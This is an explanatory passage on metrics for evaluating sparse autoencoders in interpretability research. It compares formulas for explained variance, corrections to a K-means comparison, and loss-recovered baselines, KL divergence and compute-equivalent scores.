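A better curve may also depend on having more dense latents. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have more dense latents than Gated SAEs, an older design that computes which latents fire separately from how strongly they fire. JumpReLU SAEs also have a better curve than Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that Gated SAEs may be close to the best curve possible without dense latents, in which case removing the dense latents from a JumpReLU SAE would reduce its advantage.

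## Explained variance and its rival formulas

The error on a sparsity-fidelity curve usually starts life as an MSE. Write $e_t = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2$ for the squared error on token $t$. The MSE over $N$ tokens is then

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} e_t$$

or that number divided by $d$, if the code averages over entries. Either way it can't be compared between layers: *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* plots the reconstruction losses of two layers from a single training run, and the two curves sit on different scales.

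Explained variance puts the error on a common scale by comparing the SAE with the laziest possible reconstruction, one that returns the same vector $c$ for every token. The average squared error of that constant guess is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\lVert x_t - c \rVert_2^2 = V + \lVert \mu - c \rVert_2^2$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $V$ is the variance, the average squared distance of an activation from $\mu$. The best constant guess is therefore $\mu$ itself, and its error is $V$. Dividing the SAE's error by this one gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and explained variance is what remains:

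$$\text{EV}_{\text{pooled}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \mu \rVert_2^2}$$

An SAE with no active latents outputs only its offset $b_{dec}$, so it can score at most 0%. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%. A score below zero means that the mean activation would have been a better reconstruction than the SAE's output.

Joseph Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, describes the metric as the MSE normalised by the overall variance. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) uses the same quantity under its statistical name, $R^2$. For SAEs with $k = 8$, it reports 0.807 at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and 0.961 at layer 12 of a larger Pythia model.

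Several of the choices that make MSE awkward cancel in the ratio. Multiplying every activation by a constant $c$ multiplies both the numerator and denominator by $c^2$. Summing or averaging over entries also makes no difference, as long as the code does the same for both. If it averages the error over 768 entries but sums the variance, an FVU of 20% becomes 0.026%, and the dashboard shows an explained variance of 99.97% instead of 80%. Scaling each token by its own factor doesn't cancel, so explained variance in scaled units can differ a lot from explained variance in the model's own units.

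### Who gets how much weight

The trouble starts when someone averages the ratios instead of dividing the totals. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, ran into this in 2025 when he compared his own figures with those from SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, and got nonsense. SAEBench and SAELens were computing

$$\text{EV}_{\text{token}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x_t - \mu \rVert_2^2}$$

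Here the program works out a separate unexplained share for each token and then averages the shares. The pooled formula is also an average of these shares, but a weighted one. With $v_t = \lVert x_t - \mu \rVert_2^2$,

$$\frac{\sum_t e_t}{\sum_t v_t} = \sum_t w_t\,\frac{e_t}{v_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{v_t}{\sum_s v_s}$$

so a token's weight is its share of the total variance. The per-token formula gives every token the same weight.

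How much this matters depends on how unequal the distances are. Suppose 99 of 100 tokens are at a squared distance of 1 from the mean, the other is at 901, and the SAE makes a squared error of 0.5 on every token.

| Formula | Calculation | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | $1 - 50/1000$ | 95% |
| Average of per-token ratios | $1 - (99 \times 0.5 + 0.5/901)/100$ | 50.5% |
| Pooled, outlier removed | $1 - 49.5/89.9$ | 45% |

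The outlier holds 90% of the variance, and the SAE's error on it is tiny relative to its distance from the mean, so the pooled score is very high. On the other 99 tokens, the SAE misses half of the variance around the pooled mean. The last row shows 45% rather than 50% because removing the outlier moves the mean closer to the remaining tokens, which lowers their variance. First-position activations have huge norms and can have the same effect as the outlier in a real evaluation.

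The per-token average seems more representative here, but it has the opposite weakness, because a single token very close to the mean can dominate it. Suppose 99 tokens lie at a squared distance of 1 from the mean, one lies at 0.001, and the SAE's squared error is 0.05 on every token. The pooled score is 95%, which seems right. But the ratio of error to squared distance is 50 for the token near the mean, which lowers the per-token score to 45%. If that token's squared distance were 0.0001, its ratio would be 500 and the per-token score about −405%. In a space of several hundred dimensions, few activations probably lie that close to the mean, but the formula has no safeguard against one that does.

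Heimersheim plotted the two formulas against each other for a set of SAEs and found the unexplained shares roughly proportional, with a different ratio in layer 3 than in layer 4. There is a simple case in which exactly this happens. If the size of the error has nothing to do with a token's distance from the mean, then

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{token}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{pooled}}} = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_t v_t\right)\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \frac{1}{v_t}\right)$$

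The right-hand side contains only distances, so it is the same for every SAE on that layer, though it changes from layer to layer. It is never below 1, so the per-token score is never the higher of the two. In the outlier example it is about 9.9, which turns an FVU of 5% into 49.5%. The proportionality is only rough, because errors in real SAEs presumably do depend on distance to some degree.

Either formula should rank SAEs trained on the same layer in much the same order. Comparisons between layers or models are less reliable, as are comparisons between two publications that used different code.

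A third version, which Josh Engels pointed out to Heimersheim, computes a ratio for each entry of the activation vector and averages over entries:

$$\text{EV}_{\text{dim}} = 1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\sum_t (x_{t,j} - \hat{x}_{t,j})^2}{\sum_t (x_{t,j} - \mu_j)^2}$$

The per-dimension formula gives an entry that hardly varies as much weight as one that varies enormously. Its score also depends on the axes used to write the activations. For example, suppose activations have two entries, one with variance 99 and error 1, the other with variance 1 and error 0.5. The pooled score is 98.5%, and the per-dimension score is 74.5%. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the coordinates but not the activations or reconstructions. If the two entries are uncorrelated and so are their errors, each new entry has variance 50 and error 0.75, and the per-dimension score becomes 98.5%. Rotation doesn't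 change the pooled and per-token scores, because they depend only on distances.

Crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct several layers of a model at once, raise the same weighting question. If the layers are joined into one long vector, the layer with the largest activations dominates, because four times the norm means roughly sixteen times the weight. The advice in the discussion of Heimersheim's findings was to compute each layer's score separately and average the scores only if they are similar.

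### A second definition or a bug

When Heimersheim published the discrepancy, one reader said he would be very surprised if the per-token version were a deliberate definition. It isn't a fraction of the variance, and its denominators can be close to zero. Another reader saw nothing wrong with the evaluation code, since it appeared to divide a residual sum of squares by a total sum of squares, as in the textbook formula. Heimersheim replied that those sums run over the entries of one vector, and the code averages over tokens only after the division, which gives the per-token formula.

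His own view was milder. He called the pooled formula the sensible one, and neither he nor Lucius Bushnaq, a colleague he consulted, could think of a natural quantity that the per-token version corresponds to. But he had the impression that people treated the two as alternative definitions to choose between. He described the per-token version as averaging the relative reduction in distance, and the pooled version as averaging the absolute reduction.

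The code looks more like an accident that became a convention than a deliberate choice. A researcher who wanted to give each token equal weight would have had a reason to say so, and would probably have guarded against tiny denominators. The number is still a usable measure of how well the SAE does on a typical token, which is the better thing to measure in cases like the outlier example. The problem is that it shares a name with the pooled figure.

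Heimersheim was in touch with the SAEBench developers about changing the formula or offering both, and expected that SAELens would probably get the same treatment. The current SAELens guide lists explained variance among the metrics it logs but gives no formula, so readers have to check the code of the version that produced a score to see whether it divides before or after averaging over tokens. They can also test the function on 100 vectors like those in the outlier example, with an error of 0.5 added to each, and see whether it returns 0.95 or 0.505.

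### Which mean, or none

Both formulas need $\mu$, but a training loop has only one batch at a time, so it uses the batch mean. The mean of $N$ independent tokens fits those tokens slightly too well, which on average lowers the measured variance to $(N-1)/N$ of its true value. The reduction is 1% for 100 tokens and a negligible 0.02% or so for 4,096 well-shuffled tokens.

Unshuffled evaluation batches can lower the SAE's score even though its reconstructions are the same. Tokens from the same few passages resemble each other, and subtracting the batch mean removes what they have in common. If 20% of the total variance consists of differences between batches, the variance within a batch is only 80% of the true figure, and an FVU of 10% comes out as 12.5%. In a batch with a single token, the token is its own mean, so the variance is zero and the formula is undefined.

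Averaging scores across batches also brings back the weighting problem in a weaker form. For example, nine of ten 100-token batches might contain only ordinary tokens, each at a squared distance of 1 with an error of 0.5, and score 50%. The tenth is the batch with the outlier and scores 95%. The average of the ten scores is 54.5%, while computing one score from the total error and total variance of all 1,000 tokens gives about 74%. For the same reason, the training curve jumps whenever a batch includes an extreme activation.

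A program can avoid all of this without storing the activations. The variance satisfies

$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_t \lVert x_t \rVert_2^2 - \lVert \mu \rVert_2^2$$

so it is enough to keep running totals of the squared errors, the squared norms, the activation vectors and the number of tokens. One division at the end then gives the pooled score over the whole evaluation set.

Some code leaves out the mean altogether and divides by the squared norm of the activations:

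$$\text{EV}_{\text{uncentred}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t \rVert_2^2}$$

This amounts to replacing the mean baseline with a zero baseline, where the lazy guess is the zero vector. By the identity for constant guesses, the error of that guess is $V + \lVert \mu \rVert_2^2$, so the score improves whenever the mean is far from zero. Suppose the SAE leaves half of the variance unexplained, and the squared norm of the mean is nine times the variance. The centred score is 50%. The uncentred score is

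$$1 - \frac{0.5\,V}{V + 9V} = 95\%$$

In that layer, an SAE that has learned nothing except the right $b_{dec}$ would score 90% with every latent switched off.

When the mean is small compared with the spread, the two scores are nearly equal. This is a likely reason Bloom's figures for GPT-2 small hardly changed when he started subtracting the mean. The subtraction is still worthwhile, because nobody knows in advance how large a given layer's mean is.

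### The K-means comparison

The same two faults, a missing mean and a mismatched formula, occurred together in an experiment that briefly seemed to undermine SAEs. Heimersheim asked whether a high explained variance is evidence that activations are sums of a few features. He initially thought so, because SAEs compress the 512 entries of a Pythia-70M activation into roughly 100 active latents with little loss. But the activations might instead fall into clusters whose locations the SAE learns, in which case a method that looks only for clusters should do about as well.

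K-means is such a method. It places a chosen number of points, called centroids, in activation space, assigns each activation to its nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the mean of its assigned activations, and repeats until little changes. It reconstructs each activation as the nearest centroid. In SAE terms, the centroids are the dictionary, and exactly one latent is active per token, always with strength 1. Heimersheim used 4,096 and 16,384 centroids, the same sizes as the SAEs he compared against, on activations from layers 3 and 4. He took the SAE scores from Neuronpedia, which displays SAEBench results. The k-means and SAE results both used OpenWebText in passages of 128 tokens.

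In the first results, clustering explained up to 90% of the variance with one active unit per token, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it. Heimersheim pointed out that the comparison wasn't entirely fair, since SAEs are built for a much larger L0. He therefore added a hybrid with more active units, which combines clustering with the top few directions found by principal component analysis, the directions along which the activations vary most. The hybrid beat the SAEs at most values of L0.

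Engels and Adam Karvonen, one of the SAEBench developers, then found the errors. Heimersheim had not subtracted the mean when computing the variance, and he had compared his own pooled scores with SAE scores that Neuronpedia had computed by the per-token formula. The logs he posted show the effect of the missing mean. For a dictionary of 16,384, they give these percentages:

| Principal components used | Layer 3, before correction | Layer 3, after | Layer 4, before correction | Layer 4, after |
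|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain K-means) | 90.2 | 87.4 | 82.6 | 75.1 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 90.1 | 85.2 | 78.8 |
| 50 | 94.7 | 93.2 | 88.8 | 84.0 |
| 100 | 96.1 | 95.0 | 91.4 | 87.7 |
| 200 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 94.7 | 92.5 |

In every row, the correction multiplies the unexplained share by about 1.29 at layer 3 and 1.43 at layer 4. A zero baseline should produce a constant factor like this at each layer, and the factors imply that the squared norm of the mean is about 0.29 times the variance at layer 3 and 0.43 times at layer 4. These offsets are much smaller than the factor of nine in the invented example, but they still moved the K-means scores by 3 to 8 points.

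Heimersheim called the missing mean the minor error and the mismatched formula the major one, probably because the formulas weight tokens differently. Per-token scores tend to be lower than pooled scores, so the mismatch put the SAEs at a disadvantage against K-means.

When the same formula was used for K-means and the SAEs, K-means explained 72 to 87% of the variance. That is comparable to older SAEs trained with an L1 penalty and clearly below the better ones, which often exceed 90%. The hybrid did roughly as well as the L1 SAEs. Heimersheim revised the conclusion to say that the result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs, and that clustering and SAEs lay on a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot.

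Other results complicate the comparison. A reader who repeated the experiment on Pythia first got only 60% explained variance, then 72% with Heimersheim's original variance code. On GPT-2 small, with 3,072 centroids, the same reader got about 87% for clustering and about 95% for an SAE with $k = 32$. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports 80.7% at layer 3 of Pythia-70M for an SAE with $k = 8$ and 16,384 latents, which is less than K-means with a single unit. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the text and the training budget were different (the SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens). But an SAE with eight latents per token can always imitate K-means by using one of them, so if it scores worse on the same activations, its training has fallen short. Heimersheim was also puzzled that the TopK SAEs with $k = 20$ in his comparison did badly, and he suspected that the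 public SAEs for Pythia-70M were weak.

### What a high score is evidence of

K-means represents each activation with a single centroid, so it can't express an activation as a sum of features. Where it reaches 87% explained variance, at most the remaining 13 points can be evidence for sparse sums in particular. On GPT-2 small, the SAE with $k = 32$ removed about 60% of the error that clustering had left, but it used 32 active latents per token where k-means used one centroid.

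It is still surprising that one unit does so well, and some information theory shows how surprising. Choosing one of 16,384 centroids conveys 14 bits. If the activations were a round cloud of Gaussian noise in 512 dimensions, no code with 14 bits could explain more than

$$1 - 2^{-2 \times 14/512} \approx 3.7\%$$

of their variance. Pythia's activations must therefore be very far from a round cloud, with most of the variance in a few directions, in tight clumps, or in a few extreme tokens. Any of these would raise the score of almost any method of compression. Heimersheim also tried clustering on random data and tentatively got 70 to 85%, though he had not checked the code and told readers not to trust it. If the figure is right, the random data can't have been a round cloud either.

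Clumps and features may be less clearly rival explanations than Heimersheim's experiment suggests. Suppose a text can be in any of 20 languages and on any of 50 topics. An SAE can describe every combination with 70 latents, two of them active at a time, while K-means needs 1,000 centroids, one for each pair. With 16,384 centroids, K-means has room for all of them, so its explained variance will be high even though the model's features combine additively. A similar objection to the experiment is that small models mostly represent simple facts about the current token, which cluster well, while activations in larger models probably belong to many groups at once. Others noted that K-means has long been known to be sparse dictionary learning with one active unit, so its success is in a sense the success of a very restricted SAE.

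Regions of activation space, rather than directions, may also be what carries meaning. Heimersheim said that this would be a major departure from mainstream interpretability, and that he was investigating it. On a quick look, his clusters seemed about as interpretable as SAE latents, each collecting related words or contexts. Later papers develop clustering methods further. *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* applies K-means to activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, starting with 64 groups and then splitting them further. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reads activations one at a time and groups each with an earlier one if they lie within a set distance. The activations that anchor the groups become the dictionary, and the method needs about a thousand times fewer tokens than comparable SAEs.

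Even among SAEs, explained variance at the same L0 can be higher because the encoder is better at choosing latents. Matching pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution from the activation before choosing the next. This lets them find a better combination than an encoder that chooses them all at once. The SAELens maintainers report that these SAEs sometimes explain more variance per active latent than ordinary ones, but that this doesn't necessarily make them better SAEs. The maintainers recommend against matching pursuit SAEs for anyone who just wants an SAE to use.

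## Cross-entropy loss recovered and the choice of baseline

Explained variance compares vectors, so an SAE can score well on it while losing something the later layers need to make good predictions. Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions directly. Like explained variance, it needs a baseline that counts as 0%, and the choice of baseline can change the score a great deal.

Loss recovered is calculated from the model's cross-entropy loss. For one token, this loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The evaluation averages the loss, measured in nats, over many tokens. An average loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%, on the correct token, and 3 nats to about 5%.

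### Three runs of the language model

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a complete protocol. The evaluation uses 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and none of these passages supplied activations for training the SAE. The program then runs the language model on them three times:

1. It runs the intact model and averages the next-token loss over every position that isn't padding. Call this $L_{\text{intact}}$.
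2. It runs the model again but replaces the activation at the SAE's layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and the remaining layers compute their predictions from that. This gives $L_{\text{spliced}}$.
3. It runs the model a third time with a vector of zeros in the same place. This gives $L_{\text{ablated}}$.

The score is

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

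A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. *SAEBench* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026) subtract in the opposite order in both the numerator and the denominator, which gives the same score. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) interprets the score as the fraction of the performance lost to zero ablation that the reconstruction recovers.

If the evaluation text is fixed, $L_{\text{intact}}$ and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ are the same for every SAE at that layer, so a program can compute them once. Each evaluation then needs only one pass, and the run's loss-recovered curve is the spliced loss curve flipped vertically and rescaled. If the program draws fresh text each time, it has to compute all three losses on that text, because some passages are much harder to predict than others.

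### Where the zero baseline came from

Rajamanoharan and colleagues took this definition from Anthropic's 2023 work on SAEs, which studied the MLP of a one-layer transformer. Zero is a fairly natural value there, because an inactive ReLU neuron outputs zero. Researchers then applied the formula at other sites. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) used it for SAEs trained on medical text at a residual stream layer, and both 2026 papers above still ablate to zero.

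In an online discussion of the Gated SAE paper, its authors said they kept the zero baseline for continuity with Anthropic's results and because it was easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires stating where the mean comes from. But an appendix to the paper calls zero ablation "arguably too poor a baseline" and says that mean ablation is better justified.

The appendix also argues that the choice made no difference to the paper's conclusions. For one site in one model, with the evaluation text fixed,

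$$1 - \text{LR}_{\text{mean}} = (1 - \text{LR}_{\text{zero}}) \times \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

where LR is loss recovered, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ and $L_{\text{mean}}$ are the losses under the two kinds of ablation. The fraction on the right does not depend on the SAE. Switching baselines therefore relabels the vertical axis of a sparsity-fidelity curve and leaves its shape and the ranking of SAEs alone. This is correct, and it is a good defence for a paper that compares two kinds of SAE at the same site. It doesn't help someone who compares scores between sites, or who takes 97% as a sign that the SAE has captured nearly everything.

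### Zeros in the residual stream

The residual stream holds everything the earlier layers have computed, including which token is at each position. Replacing it with zeros leaves the later layers with no information about the input. An MLP or attention output is only one contribution to the stream, so the model usually predicts almost as well when only that output is replaced with zeros.

The table below gives some of Rajamanoharan and colleagues' results for ordinary L1-trained SAEs on Gemma-7B, a Google language model. The model's intact loss on their text is 2.54, and the last column is the spliced loss minus this value.

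| Where the SAE sits | L0 | Zero-ablated loss | Spliced loss | Loss recovered | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 18.1 | 16.15 | 3.18 | 95.3% | 0.64 |
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 18.0 | 30.36 | 3.20 | 97.6% | 0.66 |
| Residual stream, layer 27 | 27.6 | 12.45 | 7.79 | 47.1% | 5.25 |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 11.3 | 2.59 | 2.56 | 51.0% | 0.02 |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 20.5 | 26.11 | 3.71 | 95.1% | 1.17 |
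| Attention output, layer 13 | 22.6 | 2.56 | 2.55 | 60.8% | 0.006 |

At layer 13, the residual stream SAE recovers 97.6% of the loss and the MLP SAE recovers 51.0%, but the residual stream SAE raises the model's loss by about 30 times as much. It still scores higher because loss recovered is measured relative to zeroing the activations, which raises the loss by 27.8 nats for the residual stream and 0.05 nats for the MLP output.

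The same thing happens, to a lesser degree, between layers of the residual stream. The SAEs at layers 6 and 13 have almost the same L0, but the one at layer 13 has the higher score even though it raises the loss slightly more. At layer 27 the spliced loss is 7.79, which is very poor, and the score of 47.1% reflects that, but the same spliced loss at layer 13 would have scored 81%.

The layer 27 figure of 12.45 has a simple explanation. This is Gemma-7B's last layer, so zeros there give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, and the loss of a uniform guess among them is $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.45$. Zeroing layer 13 gives 30.36, which means that the ablated model does far worse than a model that knows nothing at all. A spliced model that guessed uniformly would still score

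$$\frac{30.36 - 12.45}{30.36 - 2.54} \approx 64\%$$

at that layer.

Some component outputs are less dispensable than the ones at layer 13. Zeroing the MLP output at layer 27 gives a loss of 26.11, which is worse than zeroing the entire residual stream at that layer. The SAE trained on that MLP output scores 95.1% even though it adds more than a nat to the loss. None of the five MLP layers tested in Pythia-2.8B, the other large model in the paper, behaves like this. That model's intact loss is 1.97. Zeroing an MLP output raises it to at most 2.10, while zeroing the residual stream raises it to between 10.46 and 27.87.

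### Ablating to the mean

Mean ablation replaces every activation with the average activation, which is also the reconstruction that scores 0% on the centred version of explained variance. Every position then holds the same vector, so the later layers get no information about the text and the model makes the same prediction everywhere. Its loss can't be lower than that of the best fixed prediction, which gives each token its overall frequency in the text. Zero ablation has the same limit, but the mean vector is much more like the later layers' usual inputs, so mean ablation's fixed prediction is likely to be better.

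Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the mean over the dataset of activations, as one vector for all tokens. This leaves open whether the mean comes from the SAE's training text or the evaluation text, and whether it includes first-position activations. Including them matters for short passages. If a first-position activation is 30 times as long as an ordinary one and the passages have 64 tokens, the first position alone adds a vector about 0.47 times the length of an ordinary activation to the mean. For passages of 2,048 tokens, the figure is about 0.015. An evaluator could also compute a separate mean for each position, which preserves the model's information about position and so gives a slightly stronger baseline.

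The main advantage of mean ablation is in evaluating very sparse SAEs. An SAE with no active latents outputs only $b_{dec}$, which training pushes towards the mean activation, so it should score about 0% against a mean baseline. Against a zero baseline, it gets a positive score just for learning that one vector. In the Gemma-7B results, for example, an SAE at the MLP output of layer 6 scores 42.3% against a zero baseline, even though its L0 of 0.2 means that at least four out of five tokens activate no latents.

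Mean ablation has its own weakness when the component hardly matters. At the attention output of Gemma-7B's layer 27, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found SAEs that scored above 100% on the zero baseline, meaning the model predicted the text better with the SAE's reconstruction than with its own activations. They attributed this to their data, which was not identical to Gemma's pretraining data. On that data, replacing the attention output with its mean lowered the loss. So *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) isn't strictly correct that the score ranges from 0 to 1. The score can also be negative, if splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss more than ablation does.

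With a mean baseline, a site like this produces nonsense. Suppose the intact loss is 2.50 and the mean-ablated loss is 2.40. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.60 then scores

$$\frac{2.40 - 2.60}{2.40 - 2.50} = 200\%$$

and one that lowers it to 2.45 scores 50%. The denominator has changed sign, so a higher score means a worse SAE.

### One SAE, several scores

Suppose the intact loss is 2, the spliced loss is 3, the zero-ablated loss is 13 and the mean-ablated loss is 7. The common ways of turning these into a single number give very different results.

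| Convention | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, zero ablation | (13 − 3) / (13 − 2) | 91% |
| Loss recovered, mean ablation | (7 − 3) / (7 − 2) | 80% |
| Two minus spliced over intact loss | 2 − 3/2 | 50% |
| Raw increase in loss | 3 − 2 | 1 nat |

The metric in the third row needs no ablated run, so it takes slightly less compute. It equals one minus the relative increase in loss, or ordinary loss recovered with the ablated loss set to twice the intact loss, here 4. But the score depends heavily on how good the language model is. If the intact loss were 1 and the SAE still added 1 nat, the score would be 0%.

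An SAE that outputs only the mean activation would score 55% in the first row and 0% in the second. GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3 on web text. If the spliced model were only that good, its loss recovered would still be 88% against a zero-ablated loss of 13, close to the SAE's score of about 91%. Critics of the zero baseline made the same point in discussing the Gated SAE paper, guessing that GPT-2 would "recover" about 90% of GPT-4's loss despite having only a tiny fraction of its abilities.

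### Averages of ratios

Even with an agreed baseline, a program can either compute a score for each batch of text and average the scores, or add up the losses across batches and compute one score from the totals. The two batches below have the same intact loss.

| Batch | Intact loss | Spliced loss | Zero-ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.5 | 12 | 95% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 50% |
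| Sum of A and B | 4 | 5.5 | 16 | 87.5% |

The average of the two scores is 72.5%, but the score from the summed losses is 87.5% because it weights each batch by how much ablation raises the loss (10 nats for A and 2 for B). Explained variance has the same problem, since averaging per-token ratios gives a different number from dividing the totals.

Averaging the ratios is riskier here because the denominator can come close to zero. A third batch with losses of 2, 2.2 and 2.1, where ablation barely raises the loss, would score −100%. Including it lowers the average score to 15%, but lowers the score computed from the summed losses only to 86%. Such a batch would be unusual for the residual stream but ordinary for an MLP or attention output, where ablation often raises the loss by a few hundredths of a nat.

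The documentation for AI Safety Foundation's *Reconstruction score metric*, part of an open-source SAE library, defines the score as the average of each validation item's own ratio, but the code on the same page keeps running sums of the three losses and divides once at the end. Both methods give 0.667 in the page's worked example because its three items are identical, each with losses of 2, 3 and 5. Testing a library on items that differ, such as batches A and B, would show which method it uses.

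Summing first is the better default. It gives the score for the evaluation text as a whole, and if the sums run over tokens, the score doesn't depend on how the text is split into batches. Adding up batch averages instead gives a half-empty batch as much weight as a full one.

### The raw increase in loss

The simplest alternative is to drop the denominator and report $L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{intact}}$. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this "delta LM loss". They suggest it in their appendix because it allows direct comparison between sites in the same model, and they adopted it in their later JumpReLU paper. It needs two runs instead of three, requires no baseline, and avoids dividing by a number near zero when ablation barely changes the loss. Gao and colleagues also use it. They subtract the intact loss because the model's loss is above zero even with a perfect reconstruction.

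Nobody can tell from a raw increase of "0.3 nats" alone whether an SAE is good, whereas a percentage seems to mean something, which is probably why loss recovered remains popular. The raw increase is also hard to compare between language models, because the same increase is worse for a better model. Going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more of a model's training than going from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last few tenths of a nat take by far the most training to gain. The raw increase also doesn't show whether an MLP's output contributes much to the model. An increase of 0.02 nats at Gemma-7B's layer 13 looks excellent, but ablating that MLP entirely raises the loss by only 0.05.

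The last objection suggests reporting both. Readers can compute every score in the running example from four losses, the intact, spliced, zero-ablated and mean-ablated. The Gated SAE paper lists all but the mean-ablated loss for each SAE, so readers can convert its zero-baseline percentages into raw loss increases.

### KL divergence

Cross-entropy looks only at the probability of the token that actually came next. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two models' whole predictions. If the intact model gives token $y$ a probability of $p(y)$ and the spliced model gives it $q(y)$, then

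$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence between the model's normal output probabilities and its output probabilities with the autoencoder's reconstruction in place is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. *faithful vs interpretable sparse autoencoder evals* calls this divergence "downstream loss" and averages it over samples.

The expected increase in loss would equal the KL divergence if the text followed the intact model's own probabilities exactly. Real text doesn't, so the two can differ, though people sometimes treat them as the same. For example, suppose the intact model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the spliced model swaps them. If each token follows half of the time, the average increase in loss is zero, but the KL divergence is about 0.08 because the predictions changed. Changes in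 loss can also cancel across passages, if the spliced model gets better at one kind of text and worse at another.

KL divergence is therefore the better measure of whether the spliced model still behaves like the original. Using it would also have avoided the confusion at Gemma-7B's layer 27, where an SAE appeared to do better than a perfect reconstruction. The increase in loss instead measures whether the spliced model still predicts text well. Recording both takes little extra compute, and *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* plots both for SAE reconstructions.

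Evaluating KL divergence takes the same two runs of the language model as the raw increase in loss, but the program must compare the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary at each position, about 256,000 for Gemma. Training on KL divergence takes more computation and memory, because the program must run every layer after the SAE at each step and store gradients for them. An SAE with a low KL divergence can still misrepresent how the model works, since the spliced model might produce nearly the same outputs through different internal computations from the ones it normally uses.

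KL divergence has no natural scale either. A value of 0.2 might mean little damage to one model and a lot to another. In a larger model, the same divergence may correspond to the loss of much more internal structure, because a small part of a very capable model may be enough to get the common, easy predictions right. Dividing by the KL divergence of an ablated model would give a percentage, but that percentage would depend on the ablation chosen as the baseline.

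### How much training compute the damage is worth

Gao and colleagues propose a scale that doesn't depend on ablation. They estimate the compute needed to train a language model from scratch to the spliced model's loss, as a fraction of the compute used to train the intact model. When they spliced their SAE of 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% against the zero baseline. They object to that baseline because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that an SAE can explain the model's behaviour very poorly and still get a high score.

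To compute the figure, the evaluator needs a curve of loss against training compute for models of the same kind. An invented one shows how the conversion works. Let $C$ be training compute as a fraction of what the intact model used, and suppose

$$L(C) = 1.5 + 0.5\,C^{-0.15}$$

so that the intact model, at $C = 1$, has a loss of 2. If splicing raises the loss to 2.2, solving for $C$ gives about 0.11. With a zero-ablated loss of 13, loss recovered is 98.2%. The made-up numbers thus land close to the real pair of figures for GPT-4, which at least shows that the two aren't in conflict. In the running example, where the spliced loss is 3 and loss recovered is 91%, $C$ is about 0.0007. The spliced model is then worth less than a thousandth of the original's training compute.

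Shortly after the GPT-4 result, an interpretability researcher on the LessWrong forum extrapolated from published scaling curves to estimate the equivalent figure for SAEs in general. The researcher estimated that splicing a leading SAE into the residual stream usually leaves a model about as good as one trained with 1% to 10% of the compute, or less. The researcher knew of no result better than GPT-4's 10%, and would have been surprised by 50% in any model with much performance to lose. The researcher described these as rough guesses. Most papers didn't report enough for a conversion, which requires the intact loss and the details of the baseline, and better SAEs may have appeared since. The estimates also concern a single SAE at a single layer. Tracing a computation through several layers requires splicing in several SAEs at once, which could reduce performance further.

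The most practical objection is that the result depends heavily on the scaling curve, which is hard to estimate accurately. In the invented example, a spliced loss of 2.2 corresponds to 11% of the compute with an exponent of 0.15, but about 3% with an exponent of 0.1 and 33% with an exponent of 0.3. When loss changes little with compute, a small error in the curve causes a large error in $C$. The measure also requires smaller trained models from the same family, in addition to the SAE and its language model. Supporters reply that these models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many families already include them.

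One of the Gated SAE paper's authors also objected that the compute-based measure can't be compared between sites, since an SAE on an attention output will always look better than one on the residual stream. Gao's side of the exchange pointed out that any measure based on reconstruction has this problem, because different parts of a model carry different amounts of important information. The author later withdrew the objection, because a compute-based score could be rescaled against an ablated model in the same way as loss recovered.

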